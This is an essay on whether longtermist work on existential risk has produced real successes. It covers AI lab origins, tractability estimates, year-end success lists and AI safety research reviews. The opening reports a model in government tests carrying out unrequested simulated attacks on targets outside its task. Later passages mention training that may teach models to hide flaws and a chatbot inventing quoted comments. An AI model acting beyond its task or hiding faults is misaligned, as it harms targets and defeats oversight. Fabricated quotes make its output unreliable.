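A more recent test shows the limits of what the institute can do. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute had tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI saw the results earlier and acted on them.

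The institute has some longtermist roots. Paul Christiano, for example, was on the advisory board of the government taskforce that became the institute. But ministers had many other reasons to act in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a major political issue.

This also makes an older claim hard to assess. The think-tank report *Future Proof* came out in June 2021, three months before Britain's National AI Strategy, which included a passage on artificial general intelligence. If that passage had led officials to set up the institute, it would be an impressive success for a small think tank. The report may have made some officials more receptive, but the government didn't put £100 million into the taskforce until 2023, and that delay suggests that ChatGPT mattered more.

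*Our Common Agenda*, the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report, proposed a Summit of the Future. At the summit, in September 2024, governments adopted a declaration on future generations and an agreement on digital technology. The digital agreement called for an international scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. So the report led to new institutions, but the panel can only advise governments, and it hasn't been shown to have changed what any developer does.

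### Did longtermists help to start the race?

The strongest objection to counting any of this as progress is that longtermists helped to create the companies that now need regulating.

There is good evidence that people worried about the danger from advanced AI helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about that danger. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on existential risk, also invested in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they helped to found OpenAI in 2015. Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

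In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later, but Open Philanthropy's grant came when OpenAI had far less money. Longtermist money mattered more to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021. In 2022 FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then one of the largest longtermist donors, provided about $500 million of a $580 million round.

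Some of these people wouldn't call themselves longtermists, and DeepMind was founded before the word "longtermism" was coined. But anyone who credits longtermism with METR's work or the idea of a scaling policy should apply the same broad standard when assigning blame.

The reply to the 2023 forum question was that less careful people might soon have founded similar companies anyway. This is plausible, because Google was already investing heavily in AI and its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. One commenter also thought Musk might have got involved in AI even without *Superintelligence*, perhaps by starting a company with no interest in safety.

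Another commenter argued that without Yudkowsky's writing, the AI safety community might barely exist, so catastrophe would come later but be more likely. The commenter also thought a popular book was riskier than academic papers, because it could reach careless entrepreneurs. But academics had mostly dismissed the subject, so writing only for them might not have built a community either.

Supporters of Anthropic add that a careful company can influence the others only if it has a leading model. The spread of safety frameworks to twelve developers and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law are some evidence for this. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy is evidence against it, because competition led the company to give up its promise to pause. Its closest competitors include OpenAI and DeepMind, which longtermists also helped. OpenAI's founders had a similar reason for starting their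 company, since they didn't want Google to be the first to build advanced AI. Each new company was started partly to make the race safer, but it also gave the others another reason to hurry.

Longtermists may have done harm that is large compared with anything the laws have achieved so far. One critic on the forum thought they might have brought catastrophic AI forward by a couple of years. If each extra year to prepare would cut the existential risk from AI by 100 basis points, as assumed earlier, that would have added about 200 basis points. Even if there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the critic is right, the expected increase is 20 basis points, and nobody has shown that the laws or company rules have cut the risk by even one basis point. But if longtermists made the leading companies more careful than the companies that would otherwise have led, and this cut the risk by more than 20 basis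 points, their overall effect would be positive.

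## What does a list of successes show about which work is tractable?

The person who asked the 2023 forum question suggested that somebody maintain a public list of good answers, and hoped it would help people stay motivated, judge how tractable work on existential risk is, and persuade others that the work matters. The list could also help donors who have already chosen existential risk decide how to divide their money between, say, DNA screening and AI.

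Tractability is how much progress people can expect from extra effort, and they often judge it by the stories they happen to have heard. A donor who knows that scientists stopped trying to build mirror bacteria, but not that 36 of 38 companies sent out pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, will probably be too optimistic about biosecurity. Stock-taking would correct this by systematically recording what a field has achieved, failed to achieve and made worse.

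One list can't easily serve all these purposes. Suppose one field runs 40 projects and 4 succeed, while another runs 6 and 3 succeed. A list of successes makes the first field look better, although its success rate is 10% and the second field's is 50%. One EA Forum writer who compiled such a list argued that people become too cautious when they dwell on failure and are more motivated when they celebrate what went well. That may be true of people already committed to the work, but a sceptic will ask about the 36 projects that didn't succeed.

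### What would ten barren years show?

Suppose someone is 50% confident that a field is tractable. They think a tractable field has a 40% chance of showing a legible success within ten years, while an intractable one has a 5% chance, because luck or a bad evaluation can look like success. Out of 200 such fields, we would expect 100 to be tractable, and 60 of those to show no success after ten years. Of the 100 intractable fields, 95 would show none. So 60 of the 155 fields without a success would be tractable, and ten years without one should lower the person's confidence to about 39%.

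If tractable fields have only a 10% chance of showing a legible success, then 90 of the 185 fields without one are tractable. The person's confidence falls only to about 49%, so they have learned almost nothing. A short list of successes is evidence that a field is intractable only to the extent that successes there would have been visible.

The person learns more from a success than from its absence. In the first set of figures, 40 of the 45 fields with a success are tractable, so a success raises confidence to 89%. In the second set, confidence rises to 67%.

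Even the larger fall might not change what a donor should do. Suppose a donation to the field does five times as much good as one to bed nets if the field is tractable, and none if it isn't. At 50% confidence that the field is tractable, the donation's expected benefit is 2.5 times that of bed nets, and at 39% it is still 1.9 times. The donor should switch to bed nets only if their confidence falls below 20%.

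Comparing how tractable fields are by counting their successes is risky. If two fields are equally tractable, but a success has a 40% chance of being visible in one and a 10% chance in the other, the first will show successes four times as often. Donors who follow the list will then move money towards the field where success is easier to see.

### Is longtermism still too young?

In these terms, the defender in the 2023 argument was saying that the right figure for a movement's first decade is closer to 10% than to 40%. The sceptic replied that longtermism is nearly as old as EA. EA's global health wing is no older and has many successes, even without counting earlier victories such as smallpox eradication.

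The comparison is fair in terms of age, but not in terms of how visible the successes are. For example, EA's animal welfare campaigners can count the companies that promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and more than 2,800 had promised this by early 2026. If similar people had spent the same years making an extinction less likely, they would have had nothing so easy to count.

The "young movement" defence is therefore reasonable for one decade, but its supporters need to say when successes should start to appear. The table shows how someone who began with 50% confidence that a field is tractable should revise that figure after one, two or three decades without a success. In this calculation, an intractable field has a 5% chance of an apparent success each decade.

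| Chance that a tractable field shows a success | One barren decade | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% in every decade | 39% | 29% | 20% |
| 10% in every decade | 49% | 47% | 46% |
| 10%, then 40%, then 70% | 49% | 37% | 16% |

Thirty years without a success would barely lower a defender's confidence, to 46%, if they keep the figure at 10% forever. But a defender who expects the movement to mature, as in the last row, should lose most of their confidence by then.

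We can test the defence in less than thirty years, because the defender expected policy wins once longtermists had reached influential posts. If longtermists held such posts for a decade and governments adopted none of their proposals, that would count heavily against the defence. It would also count against the defence if governments passed the laws they proposed but developers carried on as before.

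The record so far supports half of the prediction. California and New York passed laws on catastrophic AI risk within three years of the forum argument, and longtermist groups had campaigned for California's. But it is hard to find anything developers now do differently because of them, apart from publishing documents. Longtermists have also had more power than the word "young" suggests. Open Philanthropy gained a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017.

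### Problems of unknown difficulty

Ten years of work by five people is much weaker evidence than ten years by five thousand. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) studies how to value research when nobody knows how much work a problem needs. In a related essay, Cotton-Barratt gives examples of problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values.

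He assumes that people solve a problem completely once their total spending on it reaches some threshold, and solve none of it before then. Since nobody knows where the threshold is, he treats each doubling of total spending as equally likely to reach it. If the lowest plausible threshold is x and the highest is y, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose a problem might take anything from $10 million to $100 billion to solve, and each doubling of total spending within that range has the same chance of solving it, about 7.5%. The first $1 billion has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, people can rule out any cost up to $1 billion, so the chance for the next doubling rises to about 15%. But that doubling costs another $1 billion, whereas the first, from $10 million to $20 million, cost $10 million. Each extra dollar therefore adds about a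 fiftieth as much chance of success as it did at the start.

This calculation assumes that the problem is solvable. If there was a 50% chance at the start that it was unsolvable, then after $1 billion has been spent without success, the chance that it is solvable falls to 1 in 3, and the next doubling of spending has only a 5% chance of solving it.

Cotton-Barratt also attaches the condition that people would have recognised success if they had achieved it, which matters a great deal for existential risk. If people would recognise a solution to the earlier, certainly solvable problem only half the time, then after $1 billion and no recognised success, there is a 1 in 3 chance that somebody has already solved it without anyone noticing.

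His model also gives a reason to distrust long lists of small wins. Researchers often break a hard problem into smaller questions, but one of those may contain nearly all the difficulty. A field could then answer nine questions out of ten and still have most of the work left.

The model supports the "young movement" defence a little. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts that field's growth at around 20% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, about half of all the work ever done would have taken place in the past four years, so counting in decades overstates how much work has gone without success. But doubling the total again would take another four years of growth, and the model gives no reason to expect more from that doubling than from earlier ones. In a sequel, Cotton-Barratt adds that the value of extra work depends on the difference it makes,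 so a problem that others will soon solve anyway may be a poor choice even if it is tractable.

### What the yearly lists count

In most recent years, people in EA have published year-end lists of good news. *Good things that happened in EA this year* (2022) has 21 items, about eight of which concern existential risk. They include the launches of a biotechnology company, a fund and a project to detect new pathogens, as well as a bestselling book and a survey of AI experts. Most are outputs or new efforts, and none is a completed change in how anyone handles a dangerous technology.

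One of the eight quotes the researcher John Wentworth on a "gradual convergence toward a technical alignment paradigm". About two months later, the person who offered AI examples in reply to the 2023 forum question warned that the field still hadn't settled on its basic concepts. The list gives no test for convergence, so a reader can't tell from it which description was right.

The list's 21 items also leave out the year's largest setback, the bankruptcy of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX that November. Another forum user thought the achievements of 2022 should include the purchase of two stately homes, for about £15 million and €4 million, which EA leaders didn't announce until the press found out.

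Commenters also disputed which achievements EA could take credit for. One doubted that the movement had much to do with a European plan to stop the killing of male chicks or a British law recognising that crabs and lobsters can suffer, which were two of the five items on animals. The commenter suspected that "in EA" often just meant Open Philanthropy had paid for something.

*EA Wins 2023* has stronger entries on existential risk, including a US executive order on AI and the end of a $125 million American programme to look for new viruses. One reader suggested including setbacks, and another caught an error in a commenter's list, which counted 90 million bed nets as already distributed when the charity was partway through a nine-month distribution.

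A list of successes needs updating because successes can be reversed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but anyone who reads only the 2023 list will still count it as a success.

The following year's post was openly personal and wasn't meant to be comprehensive. In January 2026 the forum held a discussion instead, inviting people to celebrate their own or their friends' work. One user posted that Malaysia's Islamic authority had ruled that lab-grown meat can be halal, and another asked whether any EA work had led to the decision.

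The January 2026 discussion has a good example of following up a success. It reports that companies had kept 92% of their cage-free promises with deadlines up to 2024, compared with 89% a year earlier for deadlines up to 2023. The entry on California's AI law lists what developers have to do but doesn't say whether they have done it.

Individual organisations sometimes report more of their failures. *CEA's work in 2022* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2022) has a section on failures, including a university programme that didn't work as well as hoped and a forum homepage that gave too much space to community drama. These admissions are useful, but they concern field-building, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone made a catastrophe less likely. *Results from the First Decade Review* (Lizka, 2022) describes how forum users voted on the most useful posts of the past ten years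 and wrote reviews of them, for $12,500 in prizes. Nobody has run a similar exercise for projects.

### What the research reviews count

Reviews of AI safety research are more systematic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) organises the subject by task, such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI or verifying that a system works as specified. A funder can use this list of priorities to see what needs doing, but not to learn what has worked.

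Arb Research's review comes closer to taking stock. It covers about 70 research agendas from November 2024 to November 2025, and for most of them it lists papers, critics, funders and an estimated number of people working on them. It contains about 800 links, compared with 300 the year before and 200 in 2023. Arb attributes the increase both to growth in the field and to searching harder, so the fourfold increase in links since 2023 doesn't mean that progress rose fourfold.

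The number of papers is a poor guide to success. The review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into concepts that people can understand, which makes it one of the busiest agendas in the field by that count. But one of the listed outputs is a Google DeepMind report on negative results with the leading version of this technique, and the company's researchers then made work on it a lower priority.

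Arb also leaves out policy, misuse, most work on restraining AI capabilities, and anything private. It says it tries to include early, illegible work but mostly fails, and captures "legible work on legible problems". It also aims to track ideas that didn't work, but its "graveyard" of inactive work has only two entries, and three more organisations are listed as having no public results that year. Research agendas rarely end with an announcement, so the true number of failures is probably much higher.

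The checking was fairly light. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the material. They asked ten friends to read a draft, then asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts in their own areas. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) still found that three papers credited to the research company AE Studio had made-up titles. The same entry cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors, and Arb had used such models for limited tasks like extracting details from papers.

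Arb records its best guess about which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. A future edition could also record whether each agenda succeeded.

### What a better register would contain

A register meant to measure tractability should include every project above a certain size, entered when a funder agrees to pay for it. Otherwise the failures will quietly disappear. An entry for the warning about mirror bacteria might look like this, with an invented probability:

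| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 2030, no public funder is paying for work meant to produce a living mirror bacterium |
| Path to lower risk | Nobody builds an organism that could infect people, animals and crops |
| Counterfactual | An 80% chance that others would have raised the alarm just as effectively |
| Possible harm | Publicity gives somebody the idea of building one, or patients lose useful drugs |
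| Outside referees | An immunologist with no money from the project's funders, and a chemist who opposes the restrictions |
| Dates for review | 2028, 2031 and 2036 |

A success is much more informative when the claim is fixed in advance. In the earlier example, a success raised confidence that a field is tractable from 50% to 89%. Suppose the field instead waits ten years and picks its best result from twenty independent possibilities, each with the same chances as before. A tractable field is almost certain to have at least one success, but 64% of intractable fields will have one too, so a success raises confidence only to 61%.

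Groups might respond by choosing easy claims, as companies can when they write their own safety rules. To discourage this, the people running the register could ask forecasters beforehand how likely each claim is to come true without the project. If the forecasters say 95%, the group would get little credit when the claim comes true.

A list of successes needs to record harm separately, because a project can achieve what it promised and still increase the risk. The American virus-hunting programme would have scored well if judged by the number of new viruses it found. Its critics, including Kevin Esvelt, feared that the viruses might escape or that publishing them would give attackers blueprints for a pandemic.

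Publishing failures can hurt people who took a sensible risk, which is why Sempere kept his ratings of individual grants private. A register could publish the totals for each type of work and show the results of named projects only to its referees. The register would be less legible to outsiders, but they would still learn how many projects had failed.

The workload would be manageable. If referees spent five working days on each of 50 entries a year, they would need 250 days, or slightly more than one full-time job. AI could do some of the searching, but people would have to check the results. AE Studio's invented papers are one reason. Another is that when Wei Dai asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the replies to one of his posts, it made up a comment by Paul Christiano, apologised, and then attributed more invented remarks to other researchers.

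The people who want encouragement can keep their own list. It does no harm as long as nobody uses it to estimate tractability.

### When solving a visible problem makes things worse

In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai makes the most radical argument against favouring visible results. He applies "legible" to problems instead of successes. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI system, or allow its release, until the problem is solved. If they don't understand a problem, they may well go ahead without a solution.

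Suppose a company knows that its most powerful model lies, and fixing this will take five years. The model also has a subtler fault that will take seven years to fix, but the company's leaders don't take it seriously. They will release the model in year five, two years too early. If extra researchers help fix the lying in three years, the release comes four years too early. If those researchers instead convince the leaders that the second fault is real, the company waits until year seven.

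Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for existential risk. He considers making a hidden problem legible almost as good as solving it. Once leaders understand a problem, he argues, further work on it may bring the release forward while other problems remain hidden, so a researcher who has made one problem legible should move on to another that is still hidden.

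He reached this view after wondering why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. He realised that he wanted them to work on problems that AI companies didn't yet recognise.

Dai himself sets out a reply suggested by Christiano's defence of RLHF. Researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem, such as making current models behave, before they can solve a less visible one, such as supervising models more capable than people. Dai questions how promising the existing approaches to the second problem are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

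One commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable model does no damage until somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. The commenter's own concern was that progress on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. The main example was RLHF, which trains a model to give answers people like but may also make it better at hiding its flaws.

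Another commenter questioned whether leaders would wait, since competition might push them to release a model even if somebody showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, fixing a visible problem makes the model safer without bringing its release forward, because the company would have released it anyway. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when tests found a problem its leaders could see, which is how Dai expects companies to behave, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards are inadequate.

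Several people weren't sure which problems Dai meant, and a reader of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* complained that neither the post nor the comments gave concrete examples. Dai responded with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the possibilities that AI systems will cooperate so well that wealth and power become concentrated, and that attackers will have a lasting advantage over defenders. It also includes the need for AI to be good at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining all of these problems to the relevant people, even with the greatest plausible effort. He hoped future AI advisers might help, but they would also have to be good at philosophy.

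Some readers thought the idea was familiar. One pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who chooses his work by asking what would improve a company's safety plan if its staff were already handling the problem as sensibly as they could. This ordinary counterfactual reasoning leads to a milder conclusion than Dai's. If companies will fix a visible fault anyway to sell their product, outside researchers deserve little credit for fixing it slightly sooner, whether or not they also do harm.

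Dai's argument is a good reason not to rank AI safety projects by how quickly they produce visible improvements. Benchmarks that mostly measure capability carry the same risk. The argument doesn't count against every legible success, though. The warning about mirror bacteria made a danger legible to funders who had overlooked it, and they stopped paying for the work. Dai would presumably want more successes like that.

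### Secret and slow work

Some successes are illegible because publishing them would be dangerous. For example, a biologist might discover an easy way to make a virus more lethal and quietly persuade the few companies that sell a crucial ingredient to restrict it. Attackers could learn what to look for from a public entry describing this. If donors pay only for results they can read about, the biologist has a reason to choose safer topics or, worse, to publish. A referee could examine the case in private, as with confidential advice to ministers, and the register could publish only that one confidential project had succeeded or failed. The register would also have to count failures, or groups could hide bad results by calling them secret.

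A list of successes also hides partial progress on slow work. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem that needs $1 billion looks no closer to being solved after $900 million than it did at the start. A donor who drops every project without results after three years will never pay for the solution unless someone else has already done most of the work.

Real projects usually leave some signs of progress, but these can be hard to see from outside. Open Philanthropy began funding the work behind the mirror-bacteria warning in 2019, but someone reviewing it in early 2022 would have found no paper, no policy change and no scientist who had publicly given up trying to build a mirror bacterium.
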